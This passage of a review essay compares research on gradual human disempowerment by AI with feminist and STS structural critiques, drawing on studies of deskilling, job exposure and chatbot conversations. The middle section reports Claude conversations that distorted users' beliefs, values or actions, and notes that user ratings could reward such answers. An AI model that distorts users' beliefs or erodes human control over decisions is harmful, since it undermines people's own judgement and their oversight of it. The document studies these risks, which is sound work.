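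A short pause is also consistent with Dafoe's argument. The argument would face a harder test if a rival took the lead while Anthropic or OpenAI was waiting. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping altogether infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants a law that binds every frontier company, because a company that ignored voluntary rules could endanger the public. The law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help build its successors. Regulators could also block models that passed certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety, though he does not say what those levels should be.

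Congress would have to pass such a law, and President Trump has refused to slow AI development. Lotz reports that calls for restrictions are growing as the balance of power in Washington is about to shift, but most regulation so far has come from the states.

Amodei also argues that competition can improve companies' behaviour. He asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that by competing at the frontier Anthropic also encourages others to race towards superintelligence. Both effects could be real, but Amodei's evidence for the first is mainly his own experience of hiring.

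Some people may not want to stop the process. Axios reported that a number of Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand authority safely to superintelligent systems. Amodei disputed the reporting and rejected the idea that people should give up their free will to AI.

Slower training would not necessarily slow the delegation to AI that gradual disempowerment depends on. The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) welcomes a slowdown because most companies have barely begun to use the AI they already have. In a survey it cites, 88 per cent of organisations used AI somewhere in their business, but use of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, was below 10 per cent in almost every function. A pause would give managers time to redesign whole processes around AI, so delegation could even speed up.

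Workers have sometimes limited how employers use AI. Hollywood screenwriters, whose union Jedlička gives as an example of organised resistance, went on strike for 148 days in 2023. Their new contract let writers use AI if the studio agreed, but barred studios from requiring it. The writers could win this because the studios still needed their scripts. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove this kind of leverage.

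### Measuring and protecting human influence

Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. Their proposals start with measuring it. Economists already track labour's share of GDP. Kulveit and colleagues suggest also tracking AI's share, separately from labour and capital, and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI. In culture, researchers could measure how much popular content people still create. In politics, they could track the complexity of legislation, since citizens can't easily challenge a law they don't understand.

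Such figures could give an early warning, but a national average might stay level while women or migrants lost influence and a few executives gained it. Klein and D'Ignazio's principle of examining power would require researchers to break the figures down by group.

Governments could also limit AI's influence directly by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI ownership of assets, and taxing AI revenue to subsidise human participation in important sectors. Kulveit and colleagues expect such measures to be mostly stopgaps. The more value a company must give up to comply with a rule, the more it gains by getting around it. Countries that give up the economic benefits of AI may also fall behind economically, leaving the strongest economies in countries whose people have the least say.

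*Gradual Disempowerment* proposes strengthening people's influence through faster and more representative democratic processes, better forecasting, and AI systems whose work people can understand. It also suggests AI delegates that would argue for a person's interests while keeping up with other AI systems. Its last and least developed proposal is "ecosystem alignment", which means aligning whole societies of people and machines. This needs fundamental research, according to the paper, because we lack a convincing picture of how very capable AI could fit into society without ending meaningful human influence.

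### Design, refusal and democratic control

Feminist and STS writers usually begin with one technology and the people it harms. *Design Justice* (Sasha Costanza-Chock, 2020) opens with an airport body scanner. The operator selects male or female, and the machine flags bodies that don't fit the selected category. Trans and non-binary travellers, such as Costanza-Chock, are therefore likely to face a search. Supporters of design justice want the people whom a design affects to lead the work and share control of the result. They think consultation is not enough, because a company can take people's ideas and keep all the power and profit.

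Workers have tried something similar. In the early 1980s, Scandinavian researchers and the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union designed computer tools for laying out newspaper pages, aiming to preserve skilled work. This approach requires someone to decide who counts as affected. Cockburn's study of compositors shows how that can go wrong, since a union can defend its members' skills and still keep women out of the trade.

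The people affected may also decide that no version of a technology is acceptable. In 2019 San Francisco banned its police and other city departments from using facial recognition. More accurate software would not have resolved D'Ignazio and Klein's worry about police surveillance.

In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner suggested a temporary refusal, in which people would disconnect from a chosen system to find out how much they depended on it. This would serve much the same purpose as the measurements Kulveit and colleagues want, but it would test dependence by experiment. For instance, a hospital that ran without its scheduling software for a week would learn whether anyone there could still draw up a rota.

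The two sides agree about redistribution more than we might expect. Young argued that theories of justice focused too much on who gets what and too little on who makes the decisions. By that standard, a generous basic income could leave people just as powerless as before. Kulveit and colleagues have a similar worry about dependence on the state.

From 1987, Denmark's Board of Technology gave people a say by bringing together panels of ordinary citizens, who questioned experts and wrote recommendations for politicians. The panels could only advise. They also took months to organise, so a government that believed it was in a race might not wait for them.

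### Whose influence should people protect?

Suppose a law requires a human official to approve every refusal of welfare benefits. *Gradual Disempowerment* implies that this would keep the state partly dependent on human judgement. A structural critic would ask which official decides, and whom that official answers to. Human discretion also allowed white caseworkers to keep Black families off welfare. If the law only preserves the influence people already have, it also preserves officials' power to exclude people in this way.

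Changing who holds power would not be enough either. If the staff of an insurance company took it over and ran it democratically, they would still have to compete with insurers that let AI settle every claim, and they might reluctantly vote to do the same. The structural remedies are therefore more likely to last if they come with rules that bind competitors. It would also be fairer for the safety remedies to give influence first to people who have little of it.

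Refusal is harder to justify for AI delegates. Few tenants in the American housing courts that McKeown describes have a lawyer. A delegate that knew the law and filed the papers on time could keep some of them in their homes, so a critic who cares about them should hesitate to reject it. But landlords could use delegates too, perhaps to bring many more cases. Tenants who used delegates would also come to rely on the companies that supplied them. And if people let delegates do all their bargaining, they might lose the ability to tell whether a delegate was serving them well.

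Refusal works best while the people who refuse are still needed, as the screenwriters were. People in that position could use their leverage to settle who will own the delegates, how a person can overrule one, and whether anyone may do without them. A union can back these demands today by threatening to strike, but it may lose that leverage once the delegates do its members' work.

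## Who has lost influence to AI systems so far?

If AI gives a landlord with a lawyer exactly as much influence as it takes from a tenant facing eviction, humanity as a whole has lost none. Structural critics care mostly about how influence is divided among people, which the total doesn't show.

In a footnote, Kulveit and colleagues set aside whether today's institutions are just. This answers the charge that they are defending the present order, but not the question of whose influence researchers should measure.

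Safety researchers can take inequality into account. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, design a goal for AI systems that would make them protect people's power, especially that of people who have little. They measure a person's power by the number of goals that person could attain. Someone who can reliably choose among *k* goals has log₂ *k* bits of power, so eight goals give 3 bits and two goals give 1 bit. The power of a whole group is then

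P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where *I* is each person's power in bits and *ξ* is a positive number that affects how heavily inequality counts.

Suppose *ξ* is 1 and the group consists of one person with eight attainable goals and another with two. P is then −log₂(1/8 + 1/2), or about 0.68. If AI raises the first person's attainable goals to 1,024 and cuts the second person's to one, the sum of their individual power rises from 4 bits to 10, but P falls to about zero, so the pair is less powerful by this measure. The formula is theoretical and doesn't show who has lost power so far.

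### What each explanation predicts

Structural critics would expect people who already have little influence to lose the most to AI, because owners and managers choose what to automate and established workers defend their own positions, as Cockburn's compositors did. If the disempowerment account is right, losses should instead depend on what AI can do well and cheaply. A high salary would not protect a worker, and might even make them more tempting to replace.

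The two predictions often apply to the same people. A receptionist may do routine work that AI can handle, and she may have that job because employers have long steered women into such work. Cases where the predictions differ, such as a well-paid programmer whose work AI can do or a badly paid cleaner whose work it can't, are more informative. Comparing people of different rank who do similar tasks in the same occupation also helps.

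Losing influence is also different from losing a job or a skill. A translator might lose her job to AI, or keep it but forget how to translate unaided. She might also keep both but no longer choose which books to translate, because software does it instead. Only the last of these is directly a loss of influence over decisions. Losing her job or her skill could lead to such a loss, because she would have less to bargain with or be less able to spot a bad choice.

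### Disempowerment in chatbot conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for disempowerment in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and their co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person has inaccurate beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that are not authentically their own, or acts against their own values. For example, someone short of time who wants to protect a forest might ask an AI to write a public comment about it. If the comment doesn't express their real view, they have acted against their own values even though they understood the situation.

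A transcript seldom shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare this to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient knows about the illness. That control creates a potential for disempowerment even if the doctor never abuses it.

One Claude model screened out conversations of little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a second rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. On a test set, more than 95 per cent of the second model's ratings were within one level of a human's. This standard is fairly lenient on a four-level scale, since a rater could call every moderate case mild and still meet it.

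Severe potential for distorting a user's view of reality appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Severe potential for distorting value judgements and severe potential for distorting actions were rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000.

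The researchers found signs that harm had already happened in some conversations, with actual reality distortion in 0.048 per cent and actual action distortion in 0.018 per cent. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it, typically saying things like "It wasn't me."

About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development. This difference partly reflects the definition of disempowerment, which does not count help with technical tasks as a distortion, so a programmer who let Claude write all her code would barely affect the figures.

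Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in a sample of more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. A shift towards riskier topics can't fully explain the rise, because the rate also went up within those topics. The researchers could not tell whether the cause was the new Claude models released at about the same time, users becoming more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people leaving ratings.

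Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with disempowerment potential more often than average. Ratings were lower than average when users had visibly acted against their own values, probably because many of them regretted it. But users who had adopted false beliefs still rated the conversations higher than average. Companies that train AI on such ratings could therefore reward disempowering answers. The researchers tested one model that Anthropic uses to score answers in training, and found that its scores did little to encourage or discourage such answers.

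The study only slightly supports the structural prediction. Disempowerment potential was more common among users who seemed vulnerable, for instance because of isolation, illness or the loss of a home. Poverty makes some of these troubles more likely, but a rich person can also be vulnerable after a bereavement. The main results are broken down by topic and users' apparent state of mind, but not by gender or wealth.

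The definition also deliberately leaves out a person's place in society, so the study measures whether people keep their own judgement, not whether anyone has to listen to them. A prisoner who sees the situation accurately and acts on his or her own values can count as situationally empowered. By the same reasoning, a tenant rejected by a landlord's screening software would not count as disempowered if she understood exactly what had happened to her.

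### Skills that people stop using

The most discussed evidence that AI makes experts less skilled comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors in several centres performed without AI, before and after the doctors began using AI to help spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The share in which the doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

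*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) sets out several objections to this result. The study included only nineteen doctors, and the patients in the before and after groups differed in ways that affect how many adenomas they have. Budzyń and colleagues also didn't report how long the doctors took to withdraw the camera. Neither the average number of adenomas found per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, though we would expect both to fall if the doctors had lost skill. An earlier randomised trial found that this kind of AI didn't improve detection, so it is less obvious why doctors would come to rely on it. The study justifies running a better one, but we can't yet conclude from it that AI made doctors worse.

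If the result holds up, it fits the disempowerment account, because experienced specialists are near the top of the medical hierarchy. But they would have lost only a skill. They kept their jobs and still decided what to do about each growth they found, while patients would bear any harm from the growths they missed.

*AI as Teammate* (2026), on medical training, explains how such a loss could happen without anyone being careless. A doctor's decision to leave a task to AI may be reasonable and even efficient each time, but over time the doctor loses the skill through lack of practice. Supervisors can notice this decline by comparing the doctor's work with earlier assessments, and can have the doctor start practising again. They would find it harder to notice that a trainee had never learned the skill.

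Evidence from outside medicine is weaker. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people in three waves about solving problems with and without AI. The share who felt confident of solving difficult problems on their own fell from 90.0 to 72.7 per cent. For simple problems it rose from 95.2 to 100 per cent, but confidence in checking the answers fell. The study treats these changes as an erosion of skill, but people can lose confidence without losing skill, perhaps because AI has shown them mistakes they used to overlook.

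Communications of the ACM reports that law professors in Illinois found that students who used chatbots were more likely to make critical errors. The professors worried most about young and inexperienced lawyers, who might come to depend on AI as their main source of information. The errors show why someone still needs to be able to check a chatbot's answers, but they don't show that the students had lost a skill.

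A person's position at work could affect how much skill they lose. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) argues that AI will harm freelancers first. An employee may have a mentor and some support in learning to use AI, while freelancers on gig platforms have neither and are directly affected by every change in what clients want. The comparison favours the structural prediction, since people could use the same tools and fare differently because of their position. But this is a position paper and doesn't measure either group's skills.

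Ferdman (2025), in *AI deskilling is a structural problem*, focuses on core human capacities, such as thinking, caring for others, creating and exercising willpower, more than on particular skills. Ferdman argues that losing these capacities always makes a life poorer. But people have always let some skills go, and losing the ability to weave baskets may do no harm. Sharma and colleagues likewise see no disempowerment in someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS.

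People develop these capacities slowly, through practice and with the help of others who value them. An AI assistant that plans someone's day, drafts their messages and advises them on quarrels removes many small occasions for practice. The user follows plans instead of making them. Ferdman calls surroundings that limit people's opportunities in this way "capacity-hostile environments". She thinks it is unrealistic to ask individuals to resist by willpower alone, partly because willpower is one of the capacities at risk.

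Ferdman uses "structural" for the surroundings that everybody shares, whereas Young and McKeown use it mainly for arrangements that put some groups at a disadvantage. Her argument therefore doesn't predict who will lose most. But it suggests that wealth could matter, because a family that can pay for tutors and music lessons can give its children practice that AI has removed from ordinary life, and a poorer family may not be able to.

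### Women's and men's jobs

The International Labour Organization, a UN agency, found in March 2026 that 29 per cent of occupations dominated by women were exposed to generative AI, compared with 16 per cent of those dominated by men. The shares in the categories with the highest risk of automation were 16 and 3 per cent, respectively. According to People Matters, the analysis included 82 occupations dominated by women and 89 dominated by men, so the highest-risk shares amount to roughly 13 and 3 occupations.

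These are shares of occupations, so an occupation with a thousand workers counts as much as one with a million. An earlier ILO index, from May 2025, counted workers instead. In high-income countries, the jobs at highest risk made up 9.6 per cent of women's employment (UN News, 2025) and 3.5 per cent of men's (TRT World, *Women's jobs face higher AI risk than men's, UN report finds*). Women are more exposed by both methods, which makes the finding fairly secure.

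Exposure means only that AI could do many of a job's tasks. Wambi (2026), in *How AI could shape the future of Women's work*, quotes the ILO's view that most occupations will see changes in tasks, skills and working conditions rather than widespread job losses. Those changes could include closer monitoring and less autonomy, but they could also remove dull tasks and make it easier to combine work with family life.

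The pattern of exposure supports both explanations. Women are more exposed because many are secretaries, receptionists and payroll clerks, whose work is often routine and easy to put into rules. Employers and social norms helped to put women in those jobs, as structural critics would say. But a job's exposure depends on what AI can do. Many building labourers earn little and have low status, yet AI threatens them less than it threatens office staff. Jobs in software, finance and the media are also among the more exposed.

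Differences between countries favour the disempowerment account more clearly. In high-income countries 41 per cent of jobs are exposed to generative AI, compared with 11 per cent in low-income countries. If exposure simply followed existing disadvantage, we would expect the opposite. A structural critic could reply that workers in poor countries may also miss out on the benefits of AI, and that exposure doesn't show who ends up worse off.

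Women also have less say in how employers and developers use AI. The ILO puts their share of the world's AI workforce at about 30 per cent in 2022, only 4 percentage points more than in 2016. Seo and Chung, in *When AI Met Gender*, write that women are largely absent from decisions about which tasks to automate and how. They add that women have less time to learn to use AI because they do more unpaid care, and that people judge women who use it as less competent.

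This is some of the little evidence we have about influence over decisions, but it describes a lack of influence rather than a loss. A researcher who compared women's influence before and after AI arrived might find no decline, because most women never had a part in such decisions. If we measure disempowerment only as a loss of influence, the people with the least influence will look the safest.

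### Young workers in exposed jobs

Exposure to AI has coincided with lower employment among young workers. In an August 2026 update to their research, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. The update's title begins "No Widespread Displacement", so they were not describing a general collapse in employment.

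AI is not the only possible cause. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back as interest rates rose, and the most junior staff tend to suffer first when hiring slows. Universities may also have produced more computing graduates than employers wanted. If a technology slump were the main cause, the gap should be large in software and small in other work exposed to AI, such as customer service. Employers might also be hiring fewer juniors because they expect AI to do the work soon. AI would then be affecting hiring through employers' predictions rather than through what it can already do.

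If AI did cause much of the gap, the losses reached young programmers, who are mostly well educated and well paid and not the first group a critic of class or gender inequality would have expected to be harmed. But within the occupation, the losses fell on the least senior. Senior staff may have been protected because they have knowledge that AI lacks, which fits the disempowerment account, or because they often decide how many juniors to hire, which fits the structural one. The employment figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

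A young person who can't find a first job also misses the practice that would have made them an expert. A study like the one on colonoscopy wouldn't detect this loss, because they would have no earlier performance to compare.

### Letting Claude lead the research

If AI takes influence from privileged people, we might see this early among those who build AI. In September 2026 Anthropic said that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision had risen from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. The figure relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it needs an independent check.

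Even if the figure is right, leading a project is not the same as deciding what the company should do. A researcher who supervises Claude on five projects might have more influence than before.

However, the balance of power among the company's human staff may be shifting. AI researchers have influenced their employers partly by threatening to leave, because they were hard to replace. If Claude can lead more of their work, that threat will be weaker, and executives might gain power at the researchers' expense. On the structural critique, this would be a familiar change in which control moves from skilled workers to managers. Kulveit and colleagues would add that managers could be the next to lose control. The share of work that Claude leads doesn't show whether either change is happening.

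### Which prediction fares better?

The disempowerment account better predicts which jobs AI can affect. Generative AI threatens office work more than building work and rich countries more than poor ones, and it already affects some of the best-paid technical work. The structural account is more useful for explaining why women hold so many of the exposed jobs, and it offers one reason junior workers might suffer before their managers.

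Neither account has much evidence about influence. None of these studies shows a privileged group losing control over important decisions to AI. Kulveit and colleagues can reasonably say that it is too early, since they expect owners and managers to gain at first. But the early evidence would look much the same if the structural critics were right and the process stopped at that stage, with people at the top keeping their power.

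To get better data, researchers could follow the same people for several years and record their sex, income and rank. They could test what these people can do without AI, as well as ask how confident they feel. They would also need records of who proposes each important decision in an organisation, who can overrule it, and how often anyone does.

Suppose loan officers at a bank overrule its AI in 8% of cases one year and 1% the next. The AI may have improved, or the officers may have stopped checking. The bank could find out by planting bad recommendations and counting how many the officers catch. If junior officers let the mistakes through because they feared contradicting the system, while senior officers still corrected them, the loss of influence would depend on rank. If senior officers had also stopped catching them, the loss would have begun to reach the people in charge.

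## Has either side engaged the other?

A study of the bank's loan officers would have to record how good the AI was, which safety researchers usually think about, and each officer's rank, which structural critics usually think about. Each group could therefore learn something from reading the other's work.

The two sides have engaged each other very little since *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared in January 2025, although several researchers had tried to connect the fields before then. Engaging here means naming the other side's central work and answering the argument made there. A footnote doesn't count, nor does a rebuttal of another view the other side holds.

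### What Kulveit and colleagues cite

In the main text of *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Anthony Giddens and the communication scholar Tarleton Gillespie, who studies how algorithms select what people see. They also cite Dafoe's article on technological determinism, published in *Science, Technology, & Human Values*, a leading STS journal. A search of the main text in late 2026 found no reference to Winner, Ellul or any feminist theorist.

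Dafoe's article connects Kulveit and colleagues to STS only weakly. He wrote it partly to persuade scholars of technology that they had dismissed determinism too quickly, and he later led research on AI governance, first at Oxford and then at Google DeepMind. Kulveit and colleagues adopted his point about competition, which many STS scholars would resist, but did not engage with the work he argued against.

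"Gradual Disempowerment" cites neither feminist research on unpaid work nor Winner. Its authors may have read both, and they had little space, at least in the ICML version, which covers the economy, culture and the state in eleven pages. But the omission affects the argument. To answer the feminist research, the paper would have had to make clear whether being needed keeps people free or only keeps them alive. Winner would have helped with a problem the paper itself raises, that people may come to want whatever a system supplies.

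### Replies to earlier warnings

Critics of technology have answered AI safety researchers, but mostly about sudden catastrophe. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Its first footnote cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) to support a claim about the dangers of AI with "human-competitive intelligence". The paper, by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, described language models as stitching together likely sequences of words without reference to meaning. It warned of quite different dangers, including biased training data and people's readiness to see a mind behind fluent text.

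They published a reply within ten days. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as marking synthetic media so people can recognise it. But they thought the letter drew attention to imaginary "powerful digital minds" and away from what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking data without permission and concentrating power in a few hands. They also objected to the letter's suggestion that society needed time to adapt to AI. They argued that people should not have to adjust to whatever a privileged few decide to build, and that the race to build larger models was a series of choices made for profit.

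This reply clearly passes the test, since it answers the letter by name. Part of it also bears on gradual disempowerment. The letter had asked whether people should automate away all the jobs, and the reply's complaint about adapting society to machines is close to Winner's idea of reverse adaptation. But Kulveit and colleagues could accept that companies are making choices and still expect each company to make the same choice again because its rivals will. The reply does not address this argument, since it came almost two years before their paper.

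Gebru and Émile Torres made a broader attack in "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024). The acronym stands for seven overlapping movements, from transhumanism to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Gebru and Torres argued that these movements supply much of the motivation for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), and traced them to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They thought AGI's supporters used talk of safety and benefits to humanity to avoid accountability for harm to marginalised groups.

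Gebru and Torres also argued that engineers cannot test a system meant to do everything the way they can test a translation program, because it has no definite purpose or operating conditions to test against. They therefore urged researchers to build systems for defined tasks.

The history may help explain why some people want AGI, but it doesn't show whether AI will replace human work, since a prediction with objectionable origins can still come true. The engineering argument is better, but gradual disempowerment could happen even with the kind of system that Gebru and Torres prefer. An insurer could buy one program to settle claims, another to set prices and a third to handle complaints. Even if each passed its tests, the insurer could end up with nobody able to overrule them.

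### A review that stopped too early

In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed the academic literature on existential risk from AI, using methods from STS and other fields that study claims about future technology. They searched two databases of scholarly publications on 27 September 2024 and found 233 items. After removing duplicates and screening the rest, they kept 81 peer-reviewed papers, each read by at least two of the three reviewers.

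Bareis and colleagues found many bold claims with little support. Authors often compared AI to a human competitor, or assumed that it would become conscious without explaining how. Few discussed infrastructure, the power of large technology companies, or what people might do in response. Bareis and colleagues concluded that researchers should focus less on the worst possible outcome and more on how society is using AI, since any future involving AI has to start from there.

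This is good evidence about the papers they read. But their search ended four months before *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared, so the sample can't include it. They also required peer review, because they wanted to examine arguments that had already passed some scrutiny, and this excluded blog posts such as Christiano's *What failure looks like*. They cite an earlier review's observation that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate, so requiring peer review removed much of what safety researchers read.

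In their review, Bareis and colleagues describe existential-risk arguments as centred on a power-seeking intelligence that takes control of infrastructure or humanity. That description doesn't fit gradual disempowerment, which needs no such intelligence. Kulveit and colleagues tried to do some of what the review recommends by starting from how companies, governments and audiences would use AI. Bareis and colleagues might still object that Kulveit's group pays too little attention to who owns the AI.

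The review also shows how easily critics can group their opponents together. Bareis and colleagues write that Vice President JD Vance's close ties to the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen helped bring existential risk to the centre of US policymaking. Andreessen is an odd person to name, because his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023) lists both "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among the ideas he considered enemies of progress, and so attacks both sides of this debate.

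"Super-Frankenstein and the Masculine Imaginary" is a hoax presented as a feminist critique of AI safety research. It is one of the papers that Helen Pluckrose, James Lindsay and Peter Boghossian wrote in 2017 and 2018 to embarrass academic journals.

### Who has answered *Gradual Disempowerment*?

Jedlička's charge of technological determinism is the most direct reply from a scholar who draws on STS. A search in late 2026 found no responses from four prominent critics: Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies how people work with machines; Judy Wajcman; Kate Crawford, who wrote *Atlas of AI*; and Safiya Noble, who wrote *Algorithms of Oppression*.

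The same search found no written response by Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who published *The AI Con* in 2025, but they returned to existential risk in May 2026 on their podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. Hanna opens by promising to find the worst of the AI hype and "pop it with the sharpest needles we can find". That is a reasonable way to deal with hype, but it gives the hosts little reason to look for their opponents' best argument.

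The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor came closer. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they argued that AI would change society a great deal but slowly, as electricity did, and that policymakers should worry less about a sudden takeover and more about harms such as inequality and the concentration of power. They compared this advice with Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative risks. They objected that her account still relied heavily on people such as cyberattackers, whereas their concern was "simply about the current path of capitalism". They expected the results to be extremely serious but probably not existential.

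Narayanan and Kapoor barely pass the test for engaging with Kasirzadeh, because they name her account and give a reason for disagreeing with it. But their objection doesn't work against Kulveit and colleagues, whose account doesn't need attackers either. A search in late 2026 found no reply from Narayanan and Kapoor to Kulveit and colleagues.

Their follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), tries to clear up misunderstandings of their argument and compares it with *AI 2027*, a forecast of rapid progress towards superintelligence. It also contains the beginnings of an answer to gradual disempowerment. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI brings benefits and risks when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it. Between development and deployment, companies have to build products, users have to learn to work with them, and organisations and laws may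 have to change. People can intervene at any of these stages. Many limits on an AI system's power also lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.

Suppose a bank requires a human signature on every loan. The bank's directors wouldn't abolish that rule just because software improved, but they might if customers were leaving for a rival that approves loans in seconds. Kulveit and colleagues worry about this kind of pressure on outside limits, so pointing out that the limits exist doesn't answer them. Nor does slow adoption, since they already assume a gradual process. Slow adoption would help only if people used the time to make rules that rivals also had to follow.

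Narayanan and Kapoor have a better reply in one of their own examples. Air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of not modernising are obvious. So a large, important institution can resist a better technology for decades. The example is limited, because an air traffic control service usually has no competitor that could take its airspace. The example suggests that AI might spread much more slowly through public monopolies than through banks.

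Narayanan and Kapoor explain in the guide why they think such arguments seldom make progress. They say that people who expect superintelligence and people who see AI as a normal technology hold separate worldviews, with different assumptions, vocabulary and ways of reading evidence. The *AI 2027* forecasters often ask Narayanan and Kapoor what the world will look like in 2027. When the two answer that it will be much like 2025, the forecasters press them about 2035 or 2045. Narayanan and Kapoor think detailed scenarios for such dates make sense only to someone who already shares the forecasters' outlook.

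This is partly fair, since nobody can say much in detail about 2045. But the argument about gradual disempowerment doesn't depend on a date. A critic could make no forecast and still say whether a government that no longer needed its citizens' work would keep listening to them.

Narayanan and Kapoor have had more success in person. They reported eight to ten moderated conversations with people from the other camp in about a year, and a plan for a joint statement with the *AI 2027* team. They find these discussions easier because each side can ask what the other means. There may have been similar, unpublished conversations about gradual disempowerment, so a search of publications will probably underestimate how much the two sides have talked.

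### Earlier attempts to connect the fields

Besides Kasirzadeh, at least three groups of researchers had already combined concerns from both sides before *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared.

In "Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor" (2022), Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen began with harms that others had already documented. They argued that existing AI, even without becoming more capable, could be a risk factor, meaning that it could make a catastrophe more likely without causing it alone, as smoking does for heart disease. It could do this by changing the balance of power between states, companies and citizens, and by making it harder for people to get reliable information. For example, if false stories spread by recommendation systems led people to distrust health officials, the next pandemic could be worse.

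A structural critic might welcome the evidence but dislike the reason for collecting it. In this framework, an unfair welfare system matters because it might contribute to a disaster for everyone, whereas Eubanks thinks it matters because of what it does to the people who apply.

The pause letter cited this paper too, in the same footnote as "Stochastic Parrots". Dori-Hacohen told Reuters that she agreed with parts of the letter but objected to how it used her work, because AI didn't need to reach human-level intelligence to make such risks worse. The paper was written to connect the two debates without relying on a claim about human-level AI, but the letter cited it in support of one.

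Alan Chan and colleagues brought a safety concern to the critics in "Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems" (2023). They presented it at FAccT, the main conference for research on fairness and accountability in computing, where "Stochastic Parrots" had also appeared. They treated agency as a matter of degree and named four characteristics that tend to increase it: the designers specify a goal but not how to reach it, the system affects the world without a person in between, it behaves as though it is pursuing a goal, and it plans far ahead. Software that ranks welfare applications for a caseworker would score low on all four, while a system told only to reduce fraud over five years, and able to stop payments itself, would score much higher.

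Chan and colleagues included "collective disempowerment" among the possible harms of agentic systems. They wrote that as people handed over more decisions, power might pass to the few who controlled the systems, or away from people altogether. Structural critics usually worry about the first possibility, and Kulveit and colleagues later developed the second. Chan and colleagues also insisted that calling a system agentic does not excuse the people who build and deploy it, which answers critics' common complaint that talk of powerful AI lets companies avoid blame.

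David Krueger co-wrote this paper and later co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, so at least one author of the later paper knew the fairness literature well. Ignorance is therefore a poor explanation for the missing citations.

Kyle Kilian's "Beyond Accidents and Misuse" (2024) is about what AI governance researchers call structural risk. The term became common after a 2019 essay in which Remco Zwetsloot and Dafoe pointed out that AI can cause harm without malfunctioning or being misused, by changing the conditions under which people make decisions. Kilian sorted such risks into those that begin with existing social structures, those that begin with features of the AI systems, and harmful feedback between the two. This is similar to mutual shaping, in which society and technology affect each other. Jedlička cites a 2026 version of Kilian's work as an existing call for risk research to use more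 of what other disciplines know about technology.

The shared word "structural" could still mislead readers, because a structural risk, unlike Young's structural injustice, doesn't have to fall on any particular group. If two countries' automated defences reacted to each other and started a war, Zwetsloot and Dafoe would consider that a structural risk regardless of who died.

### Why so little contact?

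Part of the explanation is where people publish. In "Mind the Gap!", Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller (2025) studied 6,442 papers on AI safety and AI ethics from twelve major conferences between 2020 and 2025. More than 80 per cent of collaborations were within one field or the other, and about 5 per cent of the papers accounted for over 85 per cent of the links between the two fields. The separation between structural critics and writers on gradual disempowerment is probably wider, because the study covered only computing conferences, and many structural critics publish books and articles in the humanities and social sciences, which also take longer to appear.

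Slow publication can't be the whole reason, though, because Bender and her co-authors answered the pause letter within ten days. But that letter had cited their work, gathered thousands of signatures and made news around the world. *Gradual Disempowerment* didn't cite Suchman or Wajcman, gather signatures or make world news, so the two may never have had a reason to read it.

Separate funding probably also keeps the groups apart. Many AI safety researchers depend on donors close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good it can and takes existential risk seriously. Gebru founded her own research institute in 2021 with money from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, among others. Grants pay for the workshops and fellowships where researchers meet. It is harder to show that grants affect what researchers are willing to read, and nobody seems to have tested whether those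 with mixed funding cite both sides more often.

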